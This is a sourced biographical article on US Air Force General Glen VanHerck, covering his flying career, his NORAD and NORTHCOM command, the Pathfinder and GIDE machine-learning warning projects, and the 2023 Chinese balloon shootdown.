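# General Glen VanHerck: Air Force career, command of NORAD and NORTHCOM, and public roles since 2024

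## Training, flying and posts before NORAD, 1987 to 2020

Glen D. VanHerck is a retired four-star general of the United States Air Force. From August 2020 to February 2024 he led both the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which have their headquarters in Colorado Springs, Colorado. The United States and Canada run NORAD jointly. It warns of attack by aircraft, missiles or space vehicles, controls the airspace of both countries and, since 2006, has also warned of threats from the sea. NORTHCOM is solely a US command, created in October 2002 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Garamone, 2020, *Nominees for Northcom, Spacecom Posts Testify at Confirmation Hearing*). It defends the US homeland, supports civilian agencies in disasters, and handles military cooperation with Canada, Mexico and the Bahamas. The same officer commands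 both and, as head of NORAD, answers to the Canadian Prime Minister as well as the US President.

VanHerck took command of NORAD and NORTHCOM after almost 33 years in the Air Force. He flew fighters for the first decade and bombers for much of the second, and spent the last three years on the staff of the Joint Chiefs at the Pentagon.

### Units, ranks and the two kinds of headquarters

Air Force officers move up through units of growing size. A flying squadron usually operates a single type of aircraft, perhaps one or two dozen, under a lieutenant colonel. Several squadrons with related work form a group, led by a colonel. Several groups form a wing, which often runs an entire base and is led by a colonel or a brigadier general. The general officer ranks above colonel are brigadier general (one star), major general (two), lieutenant general (three) and general (four).

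Those units belong to one service, which recruits, trains and equips them. The eleven combatant commands run military operations. Each directs forces from several services, either in one region, as NORTHCOM does, or for one function, as US Strategic Command does for nuclear deterrence. By law, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is outside that chain. The Chairman advises the President, the National Security Council and the Defense Secretary but commands no forces, as the Associated Press (2019) noted when the Senate confirmed General Mark Milley for the post. The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman at the Pentagon, prepares plans and passes requests between the Secretary's office and the combatant commands, but has no troops of its own. VanHerck later served in both kinds of headquarters.

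### Education and promotions

VanHerck was born in Murray, Kentucky, in 1962 and grew up in Bismarck, Missouri. He graduated from the University of Missouri in 1987 and became an officer that September through the university's Reserve Officer Training Corps program. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *General Glen D. VanHerck*, lists his degree as general studies in the March 2024 edition and liberal studies in the September 2020 edition.

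VanHerck earned a master's degree in aviation safety and management from the University of Central Missouri in 2000, while flying from nearby Whiteman Air Force Base. He earned a second, in national security and strategy, in 2008 after a year as a full-time student at the Naval War College in Rhode Island. He completed the Air Force's staff college and war college by correspondence, in 1999 and 2005. In 2015 and 2016 he took short courses for senior officers on cyberspace and information operations. None of his listed degrees is in engineering or computing, though he later made data and machine learning his main cause as a commander.

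The promotion dates come from the 2020 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *General Glen D. VanHerck*. Each date appears beside the post VanHerck held or was entering at the time.

| Rank | Date | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Second lieutenant | September 16, 1987 | Commissioned from university |
| First lieutenant | September 16, 1989 | F-15C student, Tyndall |
| Captain | September 16, 1991 | F-15C pilot, Kadena |
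| Major | August 1, 1998 | 393rd Bomb Squadron, Whiteman |
| Lieutenant colonel | February 1, 2003 | Air Combat Command staff, Langley |
| Colonel | September 1, 2007 | Student, Naval War College |
| Brigadier general | September 2, 2013 | Commander, 7th Bomb Wing |
| Major general | May 13, 2016 | Commander, Air Force Warfare Center |
| Lieutenant general | September 27, 2019 | Director, Joint Staff |
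| General | August 20, 2020 | Commander, NORAD and NORTHCOM |

### From the F-15C to the B-2

VanHerck trained as a pilot at Columbus Air Force Base, Mississippi, through 1988 and received his wings in January 1989. He spent most of that year on two more courses, an introduction to fighter flying at Holloman in New Mexico and conversion to the F-15C at Tyndall in Florida. In November he joined the 44th Fighter Squadron at Kadena Air Base in Japan. He stayed until December 1993, and his jobs included leading missions, instructing, and examining other pilots in the air.

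VanHerck went from Kadena to the US Air Force Weapons School at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, where he was a student from January to June 1994. The school takes aircrew who are already experienced instructors and trains them for about half a year in tactics, weapons and planning large missions. Its graduates then return to ordinary squadrons to teach what they have learned. VanHerck did so in July 1994, when he became chief of weapons and tactics in the 94th Fighter Squadron at Langley, Virginia, where he was also a flight commander and assistant director of operations. In May 1997 he returned to Nellis to teach the F-15C course and also served as the school's chief of safety.

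Then he changed aircraft altogether. In August 1998 he moved to Whiteman, in Missouri, to fly the B-2 Spirit.

Flying the F-15C and flying the B-2 are very different jobs. The F-15C is a fighter built to clear the sky of hostile aircraft. Its lone pilot, usually in a formation of two or four, searches with radar and shoots with missiles or a gun in fights that may last minutes. The B-2's crew of two tries to avoid such fights, and does far more of its work before takeoff. The bomber's shape and coating reflect little radar energy back to the defender, its crew flies a route between known radars, and with refueling in the air a mission can run for more than a day. Hastings (2025), in captions to Air Force photographs, describes an aircraft that can penetrate heavily defended airspace and deliver conventional or nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The B-2 also gave VanHerck some years of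 training in how an attacker gets past a radar network, before he took on the job of detecting bombers and cruise missiles approaching North America.

At a ceremony in 2014, VanHerck recalled that when he arrived at Whiteman, the B-2 had never seen combat and he thought nobody would send a $2 billion aircraft to war (Associated Press, 2014). By the time of the ceremony, he said, combat commanders regularly called on Whiteman.

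He was assistant director of operations in the 393rd Bomb Squadron until March 2001 and director of operations in the 325th Bomb Squadron for the rest of that year. From January 2002 to July 2004 he served on the staff of Air Combat Command in Langley. He began there as "program element monitor" for the B-2, the officer who tracks a single program's funding and requirements, and also headed the office that managed the command's senior officers. In January 2005, after requalifying on the B-2, he took his first command, the 325th Weapons Squadron. This is the Weapons School's B-2 unit, which is based at Whiteman because the aircraft are there. He commanded it for two years and then spent six months as deputy commander of the 509th Operations Group on the same base.

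Two biographies of VanHerck differ on his squadron commands and flying hours. The Air Force's lists one squadron command and more than 3,200 hours, while National Defense University's *VanHerck, Glen*, which dates from after his retirement, lists two commands and more than 4,000 hours. The Air Force's figure for hours looks safer, at least as a minimum. VanHerck already had over 3,000 hours in July 2012 and more than 3,200 by January 2016, according to Air Force Times' *VanHerck promoted to maj gen will command Air Force Warfare Center* (2016). The Air Force was still publishing the 3,200 figure in 2024, so it may have stopped updating it. But another 800 hours would be a lot for someone who went to the Pentagon in 2017, and the higher total covers only the F-15C, F-35A, B-2A and B-1B, not the trainers he also flew.

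### Wings, strike planning and the Warfare Center

After the Naval War College, VanHerck spent two months learning to instruct in the T-6A, a propeller-driven trainer. In September 2008 he took command of the 71st Operations Group at Vance Air Force Base, Oklahoma, which runs flying operations for a wing that trains new pilots. He became vice commander of the wing in January 2010.

That June he went to his first joint post, at US Strategic Command in Nebraska. The command's responsibilities include strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, missile defense and "global strike", according to a later nominee's answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for VADM Charles Richard, U.S. Navy* (2019). VanHerck was director of plans and integration for the component that handled global strike, meaning attacks on targets anywhere in the world. He told senators in 2020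 that the job had given him "a unique understanding of the global threats facing our nation," from both peer competitors and rogue states.

He then commanded two bomber wings in succession. On July 3, 2012, he took over the 7th Bomb Wing at Dyess Air Force Base, Texas, which flies the B-1B Lancer, a long-range bomber that carries only conventional weapons. According to Kasberg, in *VanHerck assumes command of the 7th Bomb Wing*, the commander was responsible for the welfare of more than 12,000 service members, civilian employees and relatives, and for keeping aircraft and crews ready for combat. VanHerck said he planned no significant changes right away. He asked the wing to carry out its daily mission safely and efficiently while training for the next one, look after people, keep the place fun and develop leaders.

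*7th Bomb Wing receives new commander* (Guerrero) records the handover at Dyess on February 14, 2014. One week later VanHerck, now a brigadier general, took command of the 509th Bomb Wing, the B-2 wing at Whiteman, on his third posting to the base. Lieutenant colonels and colonels he had known there in the 1990s had also been promoted. Major General Scott Vander Hamm, who presided, had met him in 1998 and remembered marking him as "another person to watch" (Pfiester, 2014, *Brig. Gen. VanHerck takes command of 509th BW*). In his speech, VanHerck discussed tight budgets, coming changes to the shape of the force, and problems nobody had yet foreseen, which he said would be "the ones that will surprise us."

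Most of these contemporary accounts come from the bases' own public affairs offices. They are good for dates and duties but contain no criticism, and it is hard to tell from them what either wing did differently because VanHerck was in charge.

In June 2015 he became director of operations at Air Force Global Strike Command in Louisiana. The command trains and equips the Air Force's bomber and land-based nuclear missile units, but Strategic Command, a combatant command, would direct them in a war. VanHerck had now worked both on planning for nuclear deterrence and on supplying the forces for it.

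He next commanded the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, which handles testing, tactics and advanced training, from March 2016 to July 2017. It had around 11,000 personnel at 34 locations in 22 states, according to *USAF Warfare Center welcomes new commander, VanHerck transitions to Pentagon* (99th Air Base Wing Public Affairs, 2017). The center included a test wing in Florida, a command-and-control wing, the Nevada Test and Training Range, and the 57th Wing, parent of the Weapons School where he had been a student and teacher. In August 2016 he addressed crews at Red Flag, the center's large combat exercise, which *Red Flag 16-4* (Miller, 2016) describes as training in a contested and degraded environment. The center was also helping to bring into service the new F-35A fighter, one of the aircraft he flew.

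Sarver writes in *Maj. Gen. Gersten takes command of USAFWC* that VanHerck "revolutionized the planning and execution of Air Force combat operations," but gives no example. Sarver also says he was leaving for a post in Joint Staff requirements. This seems to be a mistake, since the base's press release and the official biography both place him in J5, the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy.

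### The Joint Staff, 2017 to 2020

VanHerck was vice director of the Joint Staff's J5 from July 2017 to August 2018, then vice director of the Joint Staff. In the summer of 2019, President Trump picked the staff's director, Vice Admiral Michael Gilday, to lead the Navy. VanHerck succeeded Gilday and gained a third star that September. The director runs the staff's daily work for the Chairman and serves as its inspector general. Milley became Chairman within days, so VanHerck served almost all of his eleven months as director under him.

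His influence on policy in these years is harder to establish. His later biography at the National Defense University credits him with "critical roles" in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the National Military Strategy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the Missile Defense Review, the founding of US Space Command, and the responses to COVID-19 and civil unrest. The dates fit, since the defense strategy and the nuclear review both came out in early 2018, while he was the second-ranking officer in the directorate that deals with strategy, and the Pentagon re-established Space Command in August 2019, while he was vice director. But hundreds of people worked on those documents, and the biography does not specify which parts were his.

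The COVID claim has better support, because senators asked him about it at the time. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lt. Gen. Glen D. VanHerck, USAF* (2020), he wrote that the Joint Staff had been closely involved in NORTHCOM's help to the health department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency during the pandemic. It had earlier been closely involved in NORTHCOM's response to Hurricane Dorian and its support of border agents in the southwest, he wrote. He said the work had let him "both shape and participate in" key decisions about NORTHCOM's activities.

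He was more specific in person on July 28, 2020, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2020). He said the Joint Staff followed trends and needs state by state, naming Texas, Florida, Mississippi, California and Arizona, to anticipate where the next request for military help would come from. The staff had also sent NORTHCOM an order to plan for a hurricane during the pandemic. NORTHCOM responded with an estimate of how it would command such an operation, and a basic plan was ready by the time of the hearing. Senator Jack Reed said more than 31,000 military personnel were supporting the COVID response at that point.

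The hearing also covered civil unrest. Weeks earlier, police and National Guard troops had confronted protesters at Lafayette Square, beside the White House. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether those Guard troops came within VanHerck's purview. VanHerck said they did not, either in his current job or in the one he was seeking. He called the military "the absolute last resort" in domestic disorder and said he had a duty to refuse an illegal order. He added that the decision to use force would come from the President through the Secretary of Defense.

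Senator James Inhofe, the committee's chairman, said at the start that he knew of no opposition to the nomination. On August 20, 2020, VanHerck received his fourth star and succeeded General Terrence O'Shaughnessy at NORAD and NORTHCOM.

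## Data and AI projects for earlier warning at NORAD and NORTHCOM

When VanHerck took over the commands in 2020, they still passed some warnings along by telephone. If a radar picked up a Russian bomber coming from the northeast, a controller called the command center, and someone there called the right NORAD region before anyone called VanHerck's headquarters. VanHerck told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2021 that this process, which took minutes, was "not good enough."

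VanHerck wanted to regain those minutes and also to get days of notice. To regain the minutes, he had Pathfinder, a program that applies machine learning to raw data from radars and other sensors. He started the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), in which the combatant commands tried out shared data and AI tools, to get the days of notice. The public evidence for both is thin, though it is better for Pathfinder.

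### Acting before a launch

*Deter in Competition, Deescalate in Crisis, and Defeat in Conflict* (VanHerck, 2021) describes how domain awareness leads to information dominance and then to decision superiority. Domain awareness is the ability to detect and identify what is happening in the air, at sea, under water, in space and in cyberspace. Information dominance comes from pooling that data across agencies and having machines analyze it faster than an opponent can act. Leaders have decision superiority if the results reach them while they still have a choice of responses.

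VanHerck wanted to act early because he saw a gap in American deterrence. The United States deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. He doubted that this threat would stop a smaller attack, such as a few conventional cruise missiles aimed at bases where American troops would depart for a war overseas. An attacker might bet that no president would answer with nuclear weapons. The president would have to strike first and risk escalation, or absorb the attack and respond afterwards. VanHerck wanted to add "deterrence by denial", which means convincing the attacker beforehand that the attack would fail.

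VanHerck wanted interceptors to protect a short list of essential sites, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that surrounding the whole continent with them was "unrealistic and unaffordable." If his forces were shooting at missiles over North America, he told the Defense Writers Group in 2022, "we've probably failed to do our mission."

His article gives an example of the alternative, in which sensors detect unusual activity at a rival's bomber bases. Software compares hundreds of images in minutes, identifies preparations to deploy the bombers, and sends an alert with suggested responses. Commanders could move fighters to meet the bombers before they come within firing range, send a public message, or refer the matter to the State Department.

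The weak point is inferring intention from activity. Bombers loading weapons for an exercise look much like bombers loading for an attack, and a rival who knows about the software can stage or hide activity. Leaders still have to work out the rival's intention, but earlier data gives them more time to do so.

### How Pathfinder works

Pathfinder began under VanHerck's predecessor. In September 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, hired the firms Kinetica and Raven Black to build a prototype for about $3.5 million. A year later, just after VanHerck arrived, the Air Force ordered a production version under a contract worth up to $100 million over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By early 2021 NORAD's air defense sectors were using it.

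Radar picks up echoes from rain, hillsides and birds as well as aircraft, so the older software discards whatever doesn't move like an aircraft before an operator sees it. Pathfinder uses the raw, unfiltered returns and adds the position reports that aircraft broadcast, flight plans from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and weather data. A single feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day. NORTHCOM staff already had access to this material, but they had to search the files by hand.

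Machine-learning models compare the returns with normal traffic and weather to separate probable objects from noise. The software then matches returns from different sensors that belong to the same object and joins them into a track, a line showing where the object has been and where it is heading. An echo too weak to pass one radar's filter can therefore be kept if other sensors detect something in the same place. Operators see the combined tracks on one display, which highlights unusual behavior. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2* (2021) that, for a trial in March 2021, the system would also recommend which fighters to launch and show how long each option would take.

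VanHerck's usual figure for the data that the old processing missed was 98 percent. At a Pentagon briefing on July 28, 2021, he said that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across Alaska and northern Canada, had gone unanalyzed. DVIDS's *Northcom Commander Holds Briefing on Global Information Experiments* (2021) is the official recording, and *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021) is the transcript. In a talk that September, covered in The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander*, he used the same number for something different, the data that agencies did not share, including civilian and commercial data. He did not explain either measurement. Much of what the radars' filters discarded must have been weather and birds, so the loss of useful information was surely smaller than 98 percent.

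The time saved is also uncertain. Mike Brown, the Defense Innovation Unit's director, said operators have about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack is coming and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that" (*NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats*, Air Force Times, 2021). But Colonel Ross Morrell, who ran Pathfinder, said in late 2020 that he had no metrics to show whether it sped up the work.

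### The gyrocopter test

VanHerck's favorite demonstration of Pathfinder used an incident that had embarrassed NORAD. On April 15, 2015, a Florida mail carrier named Doug Hughes took off from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, in a gyrocopter, a tiny aircraft with an unpowered rotor. He flew through the protected airspace around Washington and landed on the Capitol's West Lawn. NORAD later ran that day's sensor data through Pathfinder. VanHerck said that no single system had detected the gyrocopter, but that Pathfinder found it easily when all the data was combined.

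In 2015, Admiral William Gortney, then commander of NORAD, told a House committee that several sensors had detected the gyrocopter (*Statement of Admiral William E. Gortney, United States Navy*, 2015). He said its flight fell below the threshold that the system used to tell aircraft from weather, terrain and birds.

The FAA also found the gyrocopter afterwards. Its administrator, Michael Huerta, testified that an analyst who knew where Hughes had taken off, and roughly when, searched the unfiltered radar data and spotted a slow, intermittent dot moving from Gettysburg toward the Capitol. Huerta also said that the FAA gave the Defense Department a live, unfiltered radar feed, HSToday reported. So the military already had at least some of the data, but the hard part was finding the gyrocopter in time to act, without knowing where and when it had taken off.

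Pathfinder's replay shows that the sensors had recorded enough data for software to assemble a track, so NORAD could get more out of its old radars without waiting for new ones. It doesn't show that Pathfinder would have caught Hughes on the day. The testers knew there was a gyrocopter to find. A system sensitive enough to detect one may also flag many birds, and VanHerck didn't say how many false alarms came with this detection. The replay also can't show whether an operator would have believed the alert or what anyone would have done next.

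Pathfinder's other early tests had a similar problem. Lieutenant Colonel Joshua Close, who led work on the platform, said the team tested the prototype on cases in which NORAD had failed, and it raised alerts where the older systems had not. A fairer test would also include many ordinary days.

Better evidence came from the Middle East, where a different command adopted the method for its own use, on targets that NORAD had not selected. Lieutenant General Gregory Guillot, then deputy head of US Central Command and later VanHerck's successor, said that his command had used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones in radar data normally discarded as clutter (Defense Daily, *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*).

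The commands still needed better sensors as well as better analysis. VanHerck asked for over-the-horizon radars, and Vergun's *DOD Will Deploy AI-Enabled Detection System to Monitor D.C. Airspace* describes a later plan to replace the capital's post-9/11 visual warning system with one that uses AI.

### The GIDE trials

Pathfinder deals mostly with objects already in flight. With GIDE, VanHerck wanted to see activity at airfields, ports and command posts before anything left them. Details of the first three trials come mainly from two official releases, U.S. Northern Command (2021) and NORAD and U.S. Northern Command's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*.

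| Trial | Date | Participants | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIDE 1 | December 2020 | NORAD, NORTHCOM, four other combatant commands, the Pentagon's intelligence office | Tabletop exercise on early warning of a major rival's force movements |
| GIDE 2 | March 22–23, 2021 | All eleven combatant commands | Worldwide crisis with two near-peer rivals, linked to a live-flying NORAD exercise |
| GIDE 3 | July 8–15, 2021 | All eleven combatant commands, some allies | Contested logistics against one peer rival |

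For the first trial, the organizers fed old satellite images and intercepted signals to an algorithm, which produced possible enemy moves and suggested American responses. The second trial tested three decision aids named Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia. VanHerck had completed a fourth trial by April 2022.

GIDE 3 had three stages. The first tested inexpensive data tools for earlier warning. The second covered "contested logistics", which means moving troops and supplies while an opponent tries to stop you. Commanders had to replan shipments together when a route such as the Panama Canal came under threat. The third used Matchmaker, a tool from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to suggest ways of deterring a rival in a crisis or defending in a conflict, with live aircraft or other real assets standing in for threats.

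VanHerck explained the warning method using the example of a parking lot. Software counts the cars at a site that matters to a rival, such as a command post, and learns the usual number over time. People set limits on how far the count may vary from that number. If the count goes outside those limits, the system alerts operators, who point another sensor, perhaps a satellite, at the site for a closer look. An unusual number of cars at a command post might mean that the staff are preparing something.

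He said this gave commanders days of extra warning, rather than minutes or hours. Part of that is easy to believe, because clearing a backlog of images requires no prediction. He said an analyst might not get to a satellite image for days, while software could look at it within minutes. It is harder to say whether the system would recognize preparations for an attack days before a good analyst would. In a hypothetical example for Breaking Defense, he asked readers to suppose that Washington had received three extra days' notice of Russia's troop buildup near Ukraine in March 2021, and to think what diplomats could have done with that time. He said his commands had been using the technique for over a year, but he named no real crisis in which it had provided days of extra warning.

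Much of GIDE 3 remains secret, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). VanHerck wouldn't name the opponent, though he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the trial had focused "to the west" and that Indo-Pacific Command was critical to it. The role of allies is also a little unclear, because he said they played in the experiment but Breaking Defense described them as observers.

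The published results mostly cover whether systems could connect. *Army Vantage Supports Global Information Dominance Experiment 3* (Christ, 2021), for instance, reports that the Army's data platform worked with feeds from every service and combatant command. The official accounts give no rates of correct or false alerts and no comparison with analysts working without the tools. VanHerck judged GIDE 2 a success because all the commands had worked in one shared system during a live exercise. He also said he meant the trial "to place a demand signal on the department" to move faster. GIDE was a demonstration to win over the Pentagon, and outsiders can't use it to check the claim about days of warning.

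### Escalation and human decisions

At the July briefing, a reporter asked whether these projects might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who already feared an opponent's intentions would interpret a great deal of new information in light of that fear.

VanHerck took the reporter's question to be about machines driving escalation. He said that "humans still make all the decisions" and that machines only offer options. He thought the effect would be "exactly the opposite" of what the reporter feared, because leaders who learn of a move early have time to pick up the phone or reposition forces, while those who learn late can only react and may feel forced to escalate. He added that the same information was just arriving sooner.

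The point about human decisions doesn't really answer the question, because the reporter was worried about the humans. A commander who expects an attack could choose which sites to watch, set a low threshold for alerts and then take the alerts as proof, so the loop can exist even when a human makes every decision. VanHerck also wanted the intelligence agencies to share raw data before an analyst had spent days on it. That would speed up the warning, but it would also remove a chance for someone to find a harmless explanation, such as a retirement party that accounts for the cars in a parking lot.

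His argument about time is much better. A president with three days can check the report and call the other side, which is mostly impossible in 12 minutes. But the benefit depends on how leaders use the extra time. His own article includes moving American long-range strike forces into position as one response to a rival readying its bombers. The rival would probably notice and might think the United States was preparing to attack. Earlier warning probably steadies a crisis if false alarms are rare and leaders call the other side before doing anything else. The trials produced no public evidence on either condition.

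### The 2022 complaint

In July 2021 VanHerck said the Pentagon could field these tools "tomorrow". Nine months later he told the Defense Writers Group, "I don't have what I need" in artificial intelligence and machine learning to give American and Canadian leaders enough time to decide. He said Pathfinder was not enough because it dealt with only one set of problems.

VanHerck blamed the Pentagon's procurement process, which sets requirements, develops a product, tests it and works out tactics in sequence. He thought these steps could run in parallel for software. As a combatant commander, he could also only demonstrate the tools and rely on others to adopt them, because he had no authority to buy and maintain systems for the whole department. Strohmeyer had said in 2021 that the services and other Pentagon agencies, rather than NORTHCOM, were paying for the prototypes.

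NORTHCOM asked Congress for $29.8 million for computer equipment and AI infrastructure at its joint operations center with NORAD. Defense News found the request in the command's "unfunded priority list" for fiscal year 2023, which covers things a command wants that are not in the President's budget. VanHerck also asked for just over $5 million to digitize some North Warning System sites so that Pathfinder could make better use of them. These are small sums for the Pentagon, which fits his view that ownership was the obstacle. The requests could also mean that the tools were less ready than he said, but that is hard to judge without performance data.

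### GIDE and Maven after the handover

By then VanHerck hoped Pentagon leaders would take over GIDE, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commander tasked with homeland defense warns of shortage of AI capabilities*. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the series and ran GIDE 5 in early 2023, followed by more rounds.

In August 2024 Guillot, who had succeeded VanHerck, said NORTHCOM was switching to a different product, the Maven Smart System, and expected to finish that fall. The software, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, location data and intercepted communications on one map. Guillot hoped it would "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands," according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. That closely matches VanHerck's earlier complaint that the military planned region by region while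 its rivals acted globally. Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the new system, had also supported GIDE in 2021. It is unclear how much of GIDE's own software NORTHCOM kept.

The command has since linked its version of Maven to the Army's data platform to support border security, as ExecutiveGov's *Army, NORTHCOM Link Palantir AI Systems to Strengthen Border Security* describes. The system draws on law enforcement data as well as military sources.

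When a reporter asked VanHerck in 2021 whether GIDE would lead to a "program of record", an approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, he didn't know. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record and moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had taken on GIDE. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The department thus ended up paying for the kind of shared picture VanHerck wanted, with far more than his $29.8 million.

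Maven, though, has mostly been advertised as a way to attack faster. CSIS reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In earlier exercises, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. VanHerck had promoted similar software as a way to avoid a fight. Nobody has published a comparable figure for that use, and it would be hard to produce one because prevented attacks are difficult to count.

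The Government Accountability Office found in an April 2025 report, cited by CSIS, that the Pentagon lacked a framework for its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. It also found limited awareness of the lessons from experiments.

NORAD was still working to combine its data in August 2026. Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) describes upgrades to prepare for displays that combine data and alerts, somewhat like Maven's. Guillot's March 2026 statement to senators, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*, emphasized new sensors and interceptors and did not name Pathfinder, GIDE or Maven. 256 Today's *'We are ill-equipped'* reports that Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, Guillot's deputy at NORTHCOM, answered "No" when asked at a missile defense conference whether NORAD had the sensors, legal authorities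 and decision speed to handle a swarm of cheap drones launched from inside or near the United States.

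## Operations, the Chinese balloon and the handover, 2020 to 2024

VanHerck commanded NORAD and NORTHCOM from August 20, 2020, to February 5, 2024. As a nominee, he had made tracking advanced Russian and Chinese cruise missiles his top priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *over the horizon radar*. In his first two years, the commands' most visible work was helping civilian agencies. Their best-known operation during his command was against the Chinese balloon.

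### Help to civilian agencies

When a federal agency needs active-duty troops inside the United States, the agency stays in charge of the job and NORTHCOM commands the troops. During the pandemic, the command sent military doctors and nurses to understaffed hospitals. In February 2021 the Pentagon approved five teams of 222 people each to vaccinate people at large federal sites, and more teams followed. NORTHCOM also sent soldiers, about 200 at a time, to California's wildfires in 2020 and 2021, along with C-130 transport aircraft that dropped fire retardant.

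After Kabul fell in August 2021, NORTHCOM ran the military side of receiving Afghan evacuees. More than 70,000 people passed through eight bases, where they had medical checks and waited for resettlement. The last evacuees left in February 2022.

VanHerck had doubts about another of these jobs, supporting border agents in the southwest. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023), he said he did not see it as a lasting mission for the military and would rather see the Department of Homeland Security properly funded. He thought that stopping migrants and drugs at the border dealt with symptoms of the underlying problem, the criminal networks behind them.

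### The balloon over Alaska

On January 27, 2023, intelligence officials told VanHerck that a Chinese high-altitude balloon was heading toward Alaska. They did not sound alarmed, according to an anonymous defense official in Defense News' *The military's blame game over the Chinese spy balloon*. They had briefed NORTHCOM on China's balloon program a few months before, though the earlier balloons had stayed near the equator.

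That evening VanHerck told General Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that he planned to intercept and identify the balloon. NORAD's radars first detected it on January 28, near St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. VanHerck sent up two F-35s and two F-16s carrying live weapons, and the pilots examined the balloon by eye and with their targeting pods. He later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had been about 80 percent confident of what it was carrying. He concluded that it posed no physical military threat, though he conceded that his assessment was no guarantee.

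That conclusion meant VanHerck could not order the shot himself. He could do so on his own authority only if an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. On February 12, in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), he gave firing a missile or dropping a bomb as examples of a hostile act, and maneuvering into a position to attack American forces as an example of hostile intent. Spying met neither condition, so for a balloon that only collected intelligence, the order had to come from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin or President Biden.

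VanHerck emailed Milley and Austin's military assistant on January 28, then updated the Pentagon every 12 hours. The balloon left Alaska for Canada's Northwest Territories on January 30, as the Anchorage Daily News' *Murkowski, other senators press Defense Department on military response* (2023) reported. It crossed back into the United States over northern Idaho on January 31, according to PBS's *Pentagon holds news briefing ahead of NATO secretary general visit*. VanHerck first spoke with Austin about it at 7 a.m. on February 1.

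### Why the military waited for the coast

By then the main objection to shooting the balloon down was the debris. At a briefing on February 6, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), VanHerck said the balloon was up to 200 feet tall, with a payload about the size of a regional jet that probably weighed more than a couple of thousand pounds. It had glass solar panels and perhaps hazardous batteries. He also planned for the possibility that it carried explosives to destroy itself, though he had no evidence that it did.

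Waiting also gave the United States time to study the balloon. VanHerck needed special permission for this, since the military normally may not collect intelligence inside the country. He worked with Strategic Command to shield sensitive sites along the route, and he judged that the balloon could gather little that China couldn't already get by other means. That judgment is hard for outsiders to check because he reserved the details for Congress.

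NASA estimated that debris might spread six or seven miles, so VanHerck planned to shoot the balloon down six miles off South Carolina. The shot couldn't be much farther out because US territorial waters end at 12 nautical miles, and he said there was no legal basis for shooting in international airspace. These limits left the pilots a strip less than ten miles wide.

An F-22 shot down the balloon at 2:39 p.m. Eastern time on February 4, according to VanHerck's (2023) *Statement from Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*. The fighter was at 58,000 feet and the balloon at 60,000 to 65,000 feet, according to the transcript *Pentagon Press Secretary Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera Press Briefing*. The pilot used an AIM-9 Sidewinder, which has a smaller warhead and shorter range than the alternative, the AIM-120, and so put fewer people at risk if something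 went wrong. VanHerck knew of no earlier shot at a balloon like this one. The flight's call sign was Frank 01, after Frank Luke, an American pilot who shot down observation balloons in the First World War.

Most of the heavy wreckage landed in an area about 1,500 meters on each side, in roughly 50 feet of water, and Navy crews began recovering it for the FBI. VanHerck said it was the first time NORTHCOM had engaged a target over the United States.

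### The argument in Congress

*Lawmakers slam Pentagon officials over delay in shooting down Chinese* (Stewart and Ali, 2023) reported that senators of both parties attacked the delay at a hearing on February 9. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was among the angriest. She and others asked why the military had not fired over the Bering Sea or the empty parts of her state, where debris would have endangered few people. Defense officials replied that the balloon had shown no hostile intent and had not passed over sensitive sites in Alaska, according to *DoD Struggles to Answer Questions on Chinese Balloon in Congressional Testimony* (2023).

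On March 23, Senator Tom Cotton also asked VanHerck why a shot was acceptable off South Carolina but not off Alaska. Cotton didn't dispute the decision to hold fire over the continental United States. VanHerck said that at first he had no good model of how the payload would fall. But he said that nothing physical had prevented a shot between January 28 and February 1, and that the legal basis would have been the same in either place.

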